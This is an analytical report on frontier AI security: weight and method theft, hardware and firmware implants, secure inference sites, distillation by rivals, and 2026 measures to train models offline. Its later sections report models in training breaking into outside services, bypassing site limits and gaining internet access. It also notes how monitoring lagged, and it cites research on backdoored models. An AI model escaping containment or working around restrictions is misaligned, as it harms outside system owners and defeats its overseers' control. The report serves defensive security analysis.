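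Another reply to the objection is that stolen methods soon lose their value. Several companies built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Once other researchers knew a result was possible, they could find much of the method themselves.

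This argument for guarding weights is weaker than it first appears, because weights lose value too. If open models catch up in about four months, a training method that works for two or three generations of models stays valuable for longer than any one model. The examples also concern advances that outsiders could easily see, since anyone who used OpenAI's model could tell that it reasoned step by step. A training method that leaves no trace in a model's answers could stay exclusive for years without the public ever hearing of it.

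An air gap does protect some insights. The SL5 Standard puts model development on its isolated outer network, where a hacker abroad cannot reach the research code or the records of experiments. This helps most with secrets too large to memorize. It also protects records of failed experiments, which can save a rival a lot of computing. Epoch notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more computing on experiments than on final training runs, so the ideas that reach them from other companies have evidently not spared them the testing.

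People who leave a lab take small ideas with them. AI researchers often move to competitors, and California does not enforce agreements that forbid this. Armed forces trust thousands of people with such secrets, and most keep them, but officers rarely go to work for a rival army. The staff vetting and monitoring that protect weights would help here too, but they would have to cover far more people.

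### The cost to openness

Guarding methods as closely as weights would make AI research much less open. At ISL4 a company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. RAND's example of a valuable insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival who had stolen it before its publication in 2017 would have had an advantage in every later model. But because it was public, researchers outside the companies could study the weaknesses of a method that developers came to rely on to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

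Some people who worry about the dangers of AI oppose a campaign for algorithmic secrecy because they fear it would give companies a respectable reason to disclose less about how they train their models and what goes wrong. In its "Sleeper Agents" research, for example, Anthropic planted a hidden behavior in a model and found that standard safety training didn't remove it. Other developers needed to know that, and a company that treated everything about training as secret might not have published it.

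RAND's security levels apply only to the insights a developer considers sensitive, and RAND takes no position on which should be public. A developer could therefore restrict its most efficient training recipe to the staff who need it and still publish its safety findings, test results and accident reports. But the developer would decide what counts as sensitive, and it has commercial reasons to define that broadly. Employees who are unsure whether they may discuss something will usually stay silent. A published list of what the company must always disclose would reduce both problems, though a company that wrote its own list could also shorten it.

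## Implants placed in hardware and firmware before isolation begins

Spies can also get into an isolated site through its equipment. An implant is hidden hardware or firmware that lets an attacker spy on a machine or sabotage it later. Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a component. Suppose a developer buys servers in 2026, runs them with an internet connection, and cuts the connection in 2028. Hackers abroad can no longer break in over the internet, but cutting the connection doesn't remove any implant from the previous two years.

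Attackers can install an implant by altering a part at the factory or during shipping, or by hacking the cluster while it is still connected and overwriting firmware remotely. Because firmware runs beneath the operating system, malicious code in it survives reinstalling the system and, as Guo and Tomlinson warn, even replacing the disk. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium showed that altered firmware on a rented cloud server could remain after the server passed to a new customer.

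The developer could rewrite all the firmware from clean copies on the day isolation begins. This would remove much of what hackers installed remotely, but an infected controller can report a successful update while keeping the old code, and updates can't remove a chip that someone added to the hardware. Equipment also keeps arriving after 2028. Hardware in large AI clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and each spare part could bring in another implant.

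### Parts that run their own firmware

| Part | What its firmware controls | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, the chips that do the training | Startup, memory protection | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan; memory largely from South Korea |
| Network cards and optical modules | Traffic between servers | Chips mostly from Taiwan; many optical modules from Chinese companies |
| Baseboard management controllers | Power, startup settings, firmware updates | ASPEED of Taiwan, with about 70 percent of the market |
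| Motherboards | Everything that runs before the operating system | Assembly in Taiwan, China, Mexico and elsewhere |
| Storage drives | Reading and writing of data | South Korea, Japan, China, Singapore |
| Power and cooling controls | Breakers, pumps, fans | Many countries, including Germany, Japan, the United States and China |

The ASPEED figure comes from Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project*. Gladstone also reported in April 2025 that TSMC's Arizona plant could make AI processors in large numbers, but nearly all the capacity for packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, was in Taiwan. A processor made in Arizona might therefore have crossed the Pacific twice before reaching an American data center.

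The management controller, the processor that gives administrators remote control of a server, works even when the server is off. An operator who disconnects the main network but keeps an outside link to the management network leaves these controllers exposed.

### Theft needs a way out, but sabotage does not

An implant meant to steal weights has to move terabytes out of the building, and full physical separation leaves it no network to send them over. Thiergart and colleagues want the data rate of the link out of a Weight Enclave capped so low that a theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. Isolation also makes an implant easier to spot, since no machine on an isolated network has a reason to contact an outside address. Researchers have shown that malware can send data out of disconnected computers through heat, sound and radio emissions, though usually far too slowly to steal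 a large model.

Discarded parts may be a better way to get the weights out. A common 3.84-terabyte server drive has room for a complete two-terabyte model, and an altered drive could keep a copy hidden from the operating system. If the drive failed and the site returned it under warranty, the weights would leave with it. Encrypting the weights before they reach the drive would prevent this, as would destroying failed drives on site.

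An implant can carry out sabotage without an outgoing connection. The attacker can set it to act on a certain date, or after the chips have been busy for several weeks, which suggests a large training run. Isolation stops the attacker from changing the plan or learning whether it worked, but Stuxnet damaged an isolated plant under similar limits.

The crudest sabotage would destroy equipment that is hard to replace. The security lead of a large data center gave Gladstone an estimate of at least six months to recover from a physical strike on a key component. An implant that wrecked the same component could cause a similar delay.

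A saboteur could also make the cluster fail more often. A cluster that fails every hour and takes ten minutes to recover loses four hours a day. An implant that doubled the failure rate would double that loss and add about three weeks to a 90-day run, and engineers might well blame the extra failures on immature hardware.

The most subtle form of sabotage would corrupt the model itself. Chips sometimes produce wrong results without warning, a fault called silent data corruption. Guo and Tomlinson say many defective chips get past manufacturers' tests. If an implant caused such errors deliberately, operators could mistake them for accidental ones.

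Fast16, malware from 2005, altered the results of high-precision calculation software (Paganini, *Fast16*, 2026). In *Fast16 Malware* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier considers it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and says its operators used it against Iran years before Stuxnet. Fast16 was ordinary software, so it is evidence that states want to corrupt calculations, but not that they can do so with a hardware implant.

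Corrupting a training run would probably be harder. Training tolerates small random errors, and large ones raise the training loss, so engineers can notice them and go back to an earlier checkpoint. To plant a particular weakness in the model, an attacker would also need to know which numbers the implant should change, and the layout of a model that doesn't exist yet is difficult to predict. Causing delays requires much less knowledge.

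National security professionals told Gladstone that China might copy a leading American developer's work and then sabotage the developer in a way it could deny. Isolation would hinder the copying much more than the sabotage.

### What is proven

The strongest evidence that states tamper with equipment in transit is a 2010 NSA document from Snowden's files, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. It describes how NSA staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. Photographs show staff opening a Cisco box. One implant, in equipment bound for Syria's state telecommunications company, contacted the NSA after several months and gave it access to the network. A full air gap would have prevented that contact.

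This is an agency's account of its own work, so it is good evidence that the method is practical. China's services have the skill to use the same method and much better access to factories, but the account isn't evidence that they do use it.

Flaws in management controllers are also well documented. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that lets a remote attacker bypass the login on controllers running firmware from the American company AMI. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) dates the flaw's disclosure to March 2025 and lists its severity as 10 out of 10. According to Eclypsium, the firmware runs in servers from manufacturers including AMD, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro. In June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, apparently the first in a management controller.

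NVIDIA's security researchers found similar problems in data center management firmware. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. The vulnerabilities were programming mistakes, not evidence of an implant, but they show how a hacker could have planted one before a developer isolated the servers.

The best-known claim about altered hardware has much weaker evidence behind it. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards at factories in China, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An outside firm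 that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by the story and expanded on it in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

An attacker can take control of a device by adding a chip to its circuit board. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins did this to a Cisco firewall, soldering on a cheap chip with tools that cost about $200. But there is no public evidence that anyone has put an implant in an AI training cluster or corrupted a frontier training run. That is only mildly reassuring, since few operators examine their hardware closely enough to find an implant.

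### Gladstone's claims about foreign-made parts

Gladstone warns that a national project relying on existing supply chains could fill its data centers with Chinese "trojan horses". It says that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors, and that back doors have been found in Chinese-made transformers.

The dependence on Chinese parts is real. IAPS also reports it and calls those parts especially risky, adding that products from other countries may be vulnerable too. The evidence for back doors is weaker. Gladstone cites only one story, from the broadcaster CBN, for the transformer claim. Federal officials sent one Chinese-made transformer to Sandia National Laboratories for examination, but the government has not published the findings. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices,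 including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Its sources were anonymous, and a hidden radio does not prove that anyone planned sabotage. An isolated site would still have good reason to look for one, because a radio could connect its equipment to the outside.

Gladstone also says China could compromise a project by hacking the right network and changing the firmware that goes onto finished chips. This understates the difficulty, because the attacker would usually need to get the altered firmware signed with the manufacturer's key. Gladstone's concern about ASPEED is more persuasive, because one supplier with 70 percent of the market is an obvious target. But the management controller flaw that attackers used in 2025 was in an American company's firmware. Moving production to the United States would make factories harder for China to infiltrate but would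 not improve the code.

Gladstone says some methods of tampering would get past screening, but this important evidence can't be checked because the details are redacted. A former intelligence official told Gladstone that the only guaranteed defense is to control the whole supply chain, from mining to installation. That may be true, but it isn't much help to a developer deciding which parts to secure first. Management controllers and hard-to-replace power equipment seem the best places to start, because a few implants there could do a great deal of damage.

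### Controls on suppliers and firmware

For supply chains, Thiergart and colleagues mostly refer developers to NIST's general guidance, SP 800-161. A developer must keep an inventory of direct suppliers, rank them by the harm they could cause, and buy from lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers. Its contracts must pass the security rules on to subcontractors. It must also screen outside engineers who work on critical parts. These controls catch counterfeits and careless suppliers, but they work less well against a state with an agent inside a reputable supplier.

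Accelerators in the enclaves must reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. The chip checks the signature with a key built in at the factory. The check doesn't help if attackers alter the code before the manufacturer signs it, as happened with the SolarWinds updates. It can also be faulty. In 2025 the security company Binarly showed that attackers could get altered firmware past the signature check on some Supermicro management controllers. Thiergart and colleagues set detailed firmware rules only for accelerators and leave startup checks on other parts to existing government frameworks.

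Accelerators must detect physical tampering and may respond by erasing their secrets. Chip companies must also guard against tampering during design and manufacturing, because an attacker who changes the chip could bypass every other protection.

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage any one of them can do, but gives an attacker more suppliers to try. This works well for the paired encryptors between buildings, but less well where a single bad part can stop a training run. Accelerators come from only a few suppliers, and Thiergart and colleagues accept other safeguards in such markets.

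A developer can also look for the effects of sabotage by repeating a random sample of calculations on different machines and comparing the answers, which would catch accidental errors too. The checking machines should come from another batch or maker, since identical implants might produce identical errors.

### Which defenses take years

Chip companies have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, so a developer that wants them in 2028 must ask years earlier. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Gladstone says it would also take years to move production of transformers, cables and cooling equipment out of China and chip packaging out of Taiwan. It calls for a simple American management controller that outsiders can easily audit, and suggests government purchase guarantees to create demand. The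 US government has a program of trusted chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only when they work on government contracts.

A developer that might want to isolate a site in 2028 should apply supplier inventories, contract terms and sample testing to everything it buys, starting with its next order. These measures cost far less than replacing a cluster the developer no longer trusts.

### Inspecting 100,000 accelerators

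Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical parts before first use and periodically afterward, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, at a typical eight per server, has 12,500 servers. Each server also has about eight network cards, eight drives and six power supplies, so the cluster has nearly 400,000 major parts, not counting switches and optical modules. At half an hour per part, checking them all once would take about 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 inspectors.

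Inspectors would still miss a lot. An X-ray of a circuit board can reveal an extra chip if they have a trustworthy board to compare it with, but it can't reveal altered firmware or a small change among the billions of transistors in a processor. Finding such a transistor change usually means destroying the chip, so inspectors can't check every chip this way and still have chips to use.

For accelerators, Thiergart and colleagues ask developers to test only a sample before acceptance, to confirm that the security features work. If *k* of the *N* accelerators are altered, and inspectors check a random sample of *n* and always recognize tampering, then approximately

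P(finding at least one) = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

If an attacker at the factory altered 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the attacker altered only ten, the chance would be 3 percent, and inspectors would have to check about 26,000 accelerators to raise it to 95 percent. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect widespread tampering but not tampering with a few carefully chosen parts, which may be all a saboteur needs.

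Hiding where equipment is going makes that kind of targeting harder. In 2015 Cisco's security chief said the company had shipped equipment to unrelated addresses for some customers who feared interception. That works for a few routers or replacement parts, but an order for 100,000 accelerators is much harder to disguise because very few companies could have placed it.

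## Serving the model: inference fleets and internal use

A developer can inspect every part of its training site and guard the doors, but those measures don't protect the copies of the finished weights that it puts on the servers that answer customers. Other companies often own the buildings that house those servers, and a thief who steals any one copy has the whole model.

### From one cluster to many data centers

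Developers rent much of the capacity they use to serve customers. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and OpenAI has signed up several cloud companies to run its models.

If one copy of a two-terabyte model takes up 16 accelerators, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would hold 6,250 copies in memory.

The number of sites matters more than the number of copies. Suppose a model runs at 30 sites, and each has a 2 percent chance (an invented figure) of losing the weights in a year. If the sites were independent, the chance that at least one lost them would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. Real sites share software and administrators, so the chance would be lower, but one stolen password might give a thief access to many sites at once.

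Weights are also easier to reach while a model is serving customers. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how weights are arranged in memory, contrasts the tightly controlled systems used for training with shared data centers. There, attackers could reach the weights from another customer's virtual machine, from accelerators not involved in serving the model, or by tapping the connections between chips. Memory encryption on the servers can block some of these routes.

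Developers also run the same model on chips from several makers, each with its own security design. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that handles them.

Some of the sites are abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that the useful question is which AI assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. Inference is a natural workload to place near foreign customers, but it requires the weights, so running it in another country also puts the most valuable asset there.

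Security standards have been slow to deal with this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) covers only training sites with a single owner, and warns that inference and other forms of ownership make security much more complicated.

A developer could instead keep the weights in very few places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping them, during both training and deployment, only in the data center where the model trained and perhaps a few others. The aim is to let countries check how a model is used, which requires monitoring every copy. Fewer sites would also give a thief fewer targets. But those sites would limit how many customers the developer could serve, and the developer would need to convince another country that its own insiders couldn't take a copy.

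### How much of a model's life the gap covers

If the developer isolates only training, a thief can simply wait for the release. The gap still costs the thief time, and the share of the advantage lost is roughly

share = d / (d + L)

where *d* is the number of months between the end of training and release, and *L* is the number of months after release that a stolen copy would stay ahead of what the thief could get in other ways.

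Developers rarely publish the date when training ended, so *d* is hard to find. OpenAI said GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and released it seven months later, in March 2023. It showed results from o3 in December 2024 and released a version in April 2025, so that interval was at least four months unless OpenAI trained the model further in between. Other intervals are probably much shorter. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days.

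The table takes its two values of *L* from Epoch AI, which found that, on average, open models trail the best closed models by four months and Chinese models trail American ones by seven.

| Months from training to release | Share lost if a copy stays ahead for 4 months | Share lost if a copy stays ahead for 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 13% |
| 4 | 50% | 36% |
| 7 | 64% | 50% |

A model that goes on sale one to four months after training therefore gets between an eighth and a half of the protection that permanent isolation would give. The longest gap between training and release is also the oldest, so the lower end is probably closer to current practice. The share is smaller still when measured against a model's commercial life. GPT-4 was released seven months after its training ended and stayed in ChatGPT until April 2025, so the months before release were about a fifth of the whole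 period.

Even these figures hold only if the model stays isolated until release. A developer's own staff usually start using a new model as soon as it works well, and outside testers may get access too. If they reach it over the ordinary company network, the air gap ends before release. A model that the developer never releases and uses only inside the isolated site stays protected for as long as it exists.

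### Keeping the best model inside

Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 Standard for this last case, and their isolated network includes internal deployment. The link out of a Weight Enclave is capped, so the enclave can save capacity by removing the model's reasoning and returning only the result. The strongest model could also write only the plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would then carry out.

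An internal copy of the model needs network isolation because it is often newer than any model on sale and may have fewer restrictions. An intruder with an employee's password may not need to steal the weights, because they could ask the model to explain the company's code or look for flaws in its systems. If the model ran on an isolated network, the intruder would first have to get into a building.

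Thiergart and colleagues also treat the model's answers as protected, since a rival could use them to train its own model. A company that sells access to its model can't protect the answers this way, because it has to send them to customers.

How well this design fits a company depends on where the company's best model creates most of its value. The Standard relies on forecasts by OpenAI and Anthropic for this question. But in April 2026 Epoch AI still considered AI's contribution to AI research not yet decisive, so internal use probably did not yet create more value than sales.

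Revenue is a stronger reason to doubt that the time has come. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money by selling access to models, through subscriptions or by the token, which helps pay for the chips their research needs. A developer that kept its best model to itself while a competitor sold one just as good would lose customers.

Computing budgets are less clear evidence. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving users. But most of the research money went to experiments and training runs rather than to running finished models that do research. A better test would be to compare how much computing a company uses to run finished models for itself and for its customers.

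Selling a model that is good at research also helps rivals, who can use it in their own work. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal training infrastructure and to study model architecture. If AI does more of the research, the risk of helping rivals will become a stronger reason to hold a model back.

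A developer could also keep its largest model inside the air gap and sell a smaller one that learned from it. A thief who broke into the public servers would then get only the smaller model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that frontier companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Meta said in April 2025 that it had trained Llama 4 Maverick partly with the help of Behemoth, a much larger model it had not released.

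This arrangement has two weaknesses. A good smaller model may keep much of the larger one's ability, so its theft could still be serious. The developer also has to carry the smaller model's weights out of the isolated site, perhaps every few months. Each transfer could be hundreds of gigabytes or more, crossing a boundary meant to stop such transfers, and an insider might try to hide part of the larger model in the same shipment. Inspectors would need to confirm that the drive has no hidden storage and holds only the approved file, for example by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with one that someone else calculated.

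### RAND's secure inference data centers

Operators can serve a model without connecting it to the open internet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes sites built to SL5 that run finished models. The sites would protect the weights, the algorithms and the data users send in.

The design has three main parts:

- **Partitioning.** The builders divide the system into strictly separated sections, so that an attacker who controls one doesn't automatically control the others.
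- **One-way links.** Data diodes replace ordinary connections. Questions have to get in and answers have to get out, so a site that answers requests needs a path each way. An ordinary connection also sends confirmations and error messages back along the same line, which an intruder can use to probe a machine. Diodes remove that return traffic.
- **Formal verification.** Engineers prove mathematically that a component follows its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests try only some inputs. RAND wants such proofs for the protocols that govern how data moves between sections.

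Much of the rest of the design is meant to make formal verification possible. seL4, the best-known verified operating system kernel, has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took roughly 20 person-years. The software that normally runs a large model is far bigger, so nobody could verify all of it. RAND therefore wants to include only the features the site needs, and to design them together from the overall concept down to the circuits.

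The proofs cover only what the specification describes, so they wouldn't rule out a leak through radio emissions or a chip altered at the factory. Because the two one-way links form a loop, an attacker with malicious code already inside could send it instructions hidden in questions and receive stolen data hidden in answers. The site would still need to limit how much data leaves.

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make these sites unsuitable for general use. A coding assistant that has to search the web or install new packages wouldn't work well there. Fixed software would seriously hamper a company that improves its models every few weeks, and technicians couldn't come and go freely to replace failed parts. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

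*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) makes similar choices in its design for an AI data center protected against attack by a state. It starts by listing the steps the data center must perform, then removes as many as possible. The resulting data center tolerates delays, runs only intermittently, uses fixed software and custom equipment, has no networking, restricts what can be brought in, and keeps very few people on site. An intelligence agency could use it to work through a large batch of documents overnight, but it would not suit a chatbot.

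Their slides conclude that putting controls on general-purpose systems has limited upside. This conflicts with the SL5 Standard, which puts fairly conventional AI hardware in a very secure building and surrounds it with controls. But researchers need to change their code constantly, and a site with fixed software can't support that. An isolated network like the Standard's may therefore suit developing a model, while a stripped-down site may suit running it.

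RAND says these sites could be built now with proven technologies. This is plausible for the individual components, since diodes, verified software and guarded buildings all exist, but less certain for a complete site. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. A pilot would show how much computing the site loses to failed parts and whether its intended users would put up with it.

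A secure weight module might eventually make such a building less necessary. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, calls for developing one, similar to the tamper-resistant device that RAND proposed in 2024. If it worked, a developer could install it in an ordinary connected data center. Until then, there is no good place to run a model that must both serve the public and be secure against the strongest states.

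### Copying a model from its answers

A rival can also distill a model through its public service, without stealing anything from the servers. Most leading companies forbid customers from doing this.

OpenAI made one of the first prominent accusations in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed relatively little computing. OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, as Liu (2026) recalls in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* OpenAI went further in a February 2026 letter to the House committee on competition with China, saying that Chinese companies used third-party services and unauthorized resellers to get around its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

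Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax later that month, and has since accused more companies and cited much larger numbers. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported an accusation against operators linked to Alibaba.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
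| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Accused again |

The February figures come from *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* (Tom's Hardware), and the September ones from Infobae, which reports that Anthropic also named Xiaomi and SenseTime.

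Other American developers say they face the same problem, and the US government agrees. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) lists the six companies named in the September warning from the NSA, FBI and CISA: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that since 2024 these companies had systematically drawn on American models, including Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

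The numbers are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check how it linked accounts to companies. Some of the exchanges may also not have become training data. Exame reports that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed them its answers. That would be deceptive, but the purpose may have been to give customers better answers. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since Liu notes that it used the February accusations to argue for the export controls it has long supported. Computer Weekly adds that the American companies are themselves widely accused of training on other people's data without permission, which bears on the fairness of their complaint but not its accuracy.

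A rough calculation shows why a rival would do this. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges produced a 2,000-token answer, the answers would total about 300 billion tokens. Even at $50 per million tokens, the price Exame gives for Anthropic's Fable model, they would cost about $15 million, a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading closed model.

A rival that distills a model gains less than a thief who steals its weights. The rival still needs its own chips and engineers, and it mainly copies the abilities it asks about. The thief gets the whole model at once, with what RAND called a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" it. The rival also has to keep using the developer's service, where the developer can detect it and close its accounts. Infobae reports that Zhipu AI first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but turned to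 an older model when Fable's defenses proved harder to get past.

An air gap around training doesn't stop distillation, because a rival can use the model on sale from the day of its release. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its launch. Isolation can prevent distillation only if it also covers use of the model, as with a model that never leaves the SL5 Standard's network or one that only a few vetted officials can query.

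Guarding the weights is still useful even though rivals can learn from the model's answers through distillation. The lags of four and seven months already reflect whatever rivals have gained that way, so stealing the weights would save them those months. If developers got much better at stopping distillation, the lags would probably grow, and a thief would have more to gain from breaking into the fleet.

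## Keeping models in training off the internet: OpenAI's change in 2026

Developers increasingly train models as agents, which complete tasks by browsing the web, running code and operating programs. An agent with a live internet connection can do the same on other people's computers, including ones it has no permission to use, so in 2026 developers began isolating training to protect the outside world from the model.

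A model is harder to trust during training than after release. Reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing a task, and getting around a restriction is sometimes quicker than using the method its developers intended. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post from October 23, 2026, notes that models in development may not have completed their safety training. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, about its GPT-6 Astra model, had already listed this danger separately from misuse, because a model skilled at hacking could do harm without a malicious user.

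### The incidents and OpenAI's two pauses

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that models OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July 2026. On September 20, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic also disclosed attacks and other unapproved actions by its models on outside systems, some belonging to US government agencies.

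After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By August 18 it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was holding back its largest planned run. It had begun redesigning its network controls so that a single compromised program or service could not give a model internet access.

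A month later, a misconfiguration still let a model out. Staff received an alert within 12 minutes and a reviewer picked it up three minutes after that, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, which cites OpenAI's incident report. The run failed to stop automatically as intended, and staff canceled it by hand about two and a half hours later. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were expected to pause suspicious activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. An agent can do a lot in two extra hours, which is a strong argument for blocking the connection in advance instead of relying on monitoring.

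OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on October 1, eleven days after the pause began.

### Training on a stored copy of the web

On October 23 OpenAI announced that it now trains its frontier models, and runs most of its evaluations, without live internet access. The models use what the company calls an "offline world", a large store of indexed and cached web content. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents still have browsers, code environments and tools for operating a computer, but may communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorized.

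OpenAI accepts that live internet access is useful for teaching web skills. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the company decided against it because a connection could also let a capable, misaligned agent affect systems outside the company's control. A misaligned agent is one that pursues something its developers didn't intend.

An agent can learn to search and read from stored pages, but a stored page can't respond to a new action. When an agent books a hotel room, the hotel's server has to change a record and send a confirmation, so practicing such tasks requires a simulated application. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, mentions simulated versions of the internet alongside the cached copies. It adds that nobody yet knows how well this approach works compared with the live web.

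OpenAI's models will still use the live web after release, since the company sells agents that browse and use apps for customers. The offline rule delays web access until OpenAI has more evidence about how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the same sequence, with the company relying most on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as a model's access widens.

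OpenAI says it will keep the rule until its safeguards improve enough to "justify broader internet access". Engadget points out that OpenAI didn't describe those improvements. OpenAI based the rule on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security. It can improve its own alignment and monitoring, but internet security depends on everyone who runs a server, so a strict reading of the condition could keep the rule in place for many years. Without a published test for lifting the rule, OpenAI could also drop it as soon as a competitor's agents were better at using the web.

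The rule was still in force on November 18, when OpenAI restated it and added that the July incident had shown that developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone. OpenAI has also tied the rule to its decisions about new training runs. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The idea comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where safety cases are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI has since added large-scale attack exercises by its own models to that evidence, according to the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI writes these documents itself, so their value depends on how much outsiders can check.

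On October 9, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others. It also began removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions. Anthropic announced the cutoff for evaluations, whereas OpenAI's rule also covers training.

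Anthropic considered the real-world impact of the newly disclosed cases minimal. But Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company discovered one of them, a July case, only on September 28, and that the affected city department called the delay unacceptable.

### How offline training differs from an air gap

OpenAI's rule confines the model's workload, but the company's researchers still direct experiments remotely, according to Clubic. OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. An OpenAI security engineer also said that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test the environments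 in which models train, according to UNN. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler objected that full separation would mean moving research teams into the data centers.

OpenAI's November post refers to "network and cloud perimeters" that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. A cloud perimeter is usually a set of software rules about which systems may exchange data, so this may not be an air gap. A cluster behind such a perimeter can have no route to the public internet and still accept connections from the developer's staff, or from a hacker who has taken over an employee's account.

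An earlier OpenAI rule was aimed more directly at theft. In July 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that to protect model weights, the company kept internal systems offline unless it had explicitly approved a connection.

A cap on outbound data strict enough to protect weights may do almost nothing to contain a model. Unlike a thief, who has to break into the cluster and move terabytes out, an agent in training starts inside it with permission to run code and can do damage with very little data. A hardware limit of 1 megabit per second would stretch the theft of a two-terabyte model to half a year, but the same link could carry more than 60 two-kilobyte web requests per second, enough for an agent to attack a website.

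| Measure | Against theft of the weights | Against a model reaching outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copy of the web | Little effect | Lets the developer remove the live connection |
| Sandboxes and virtual machines around the model's code | Little effect on an intruder with a staff account | First barrier the model meets |
| Monitoring of the model's actions | Little effect | Can stop a run if staff or software react in time |
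| Hardware cap on outgoing data | Can slow a theft to months | Weak, because requests are small |
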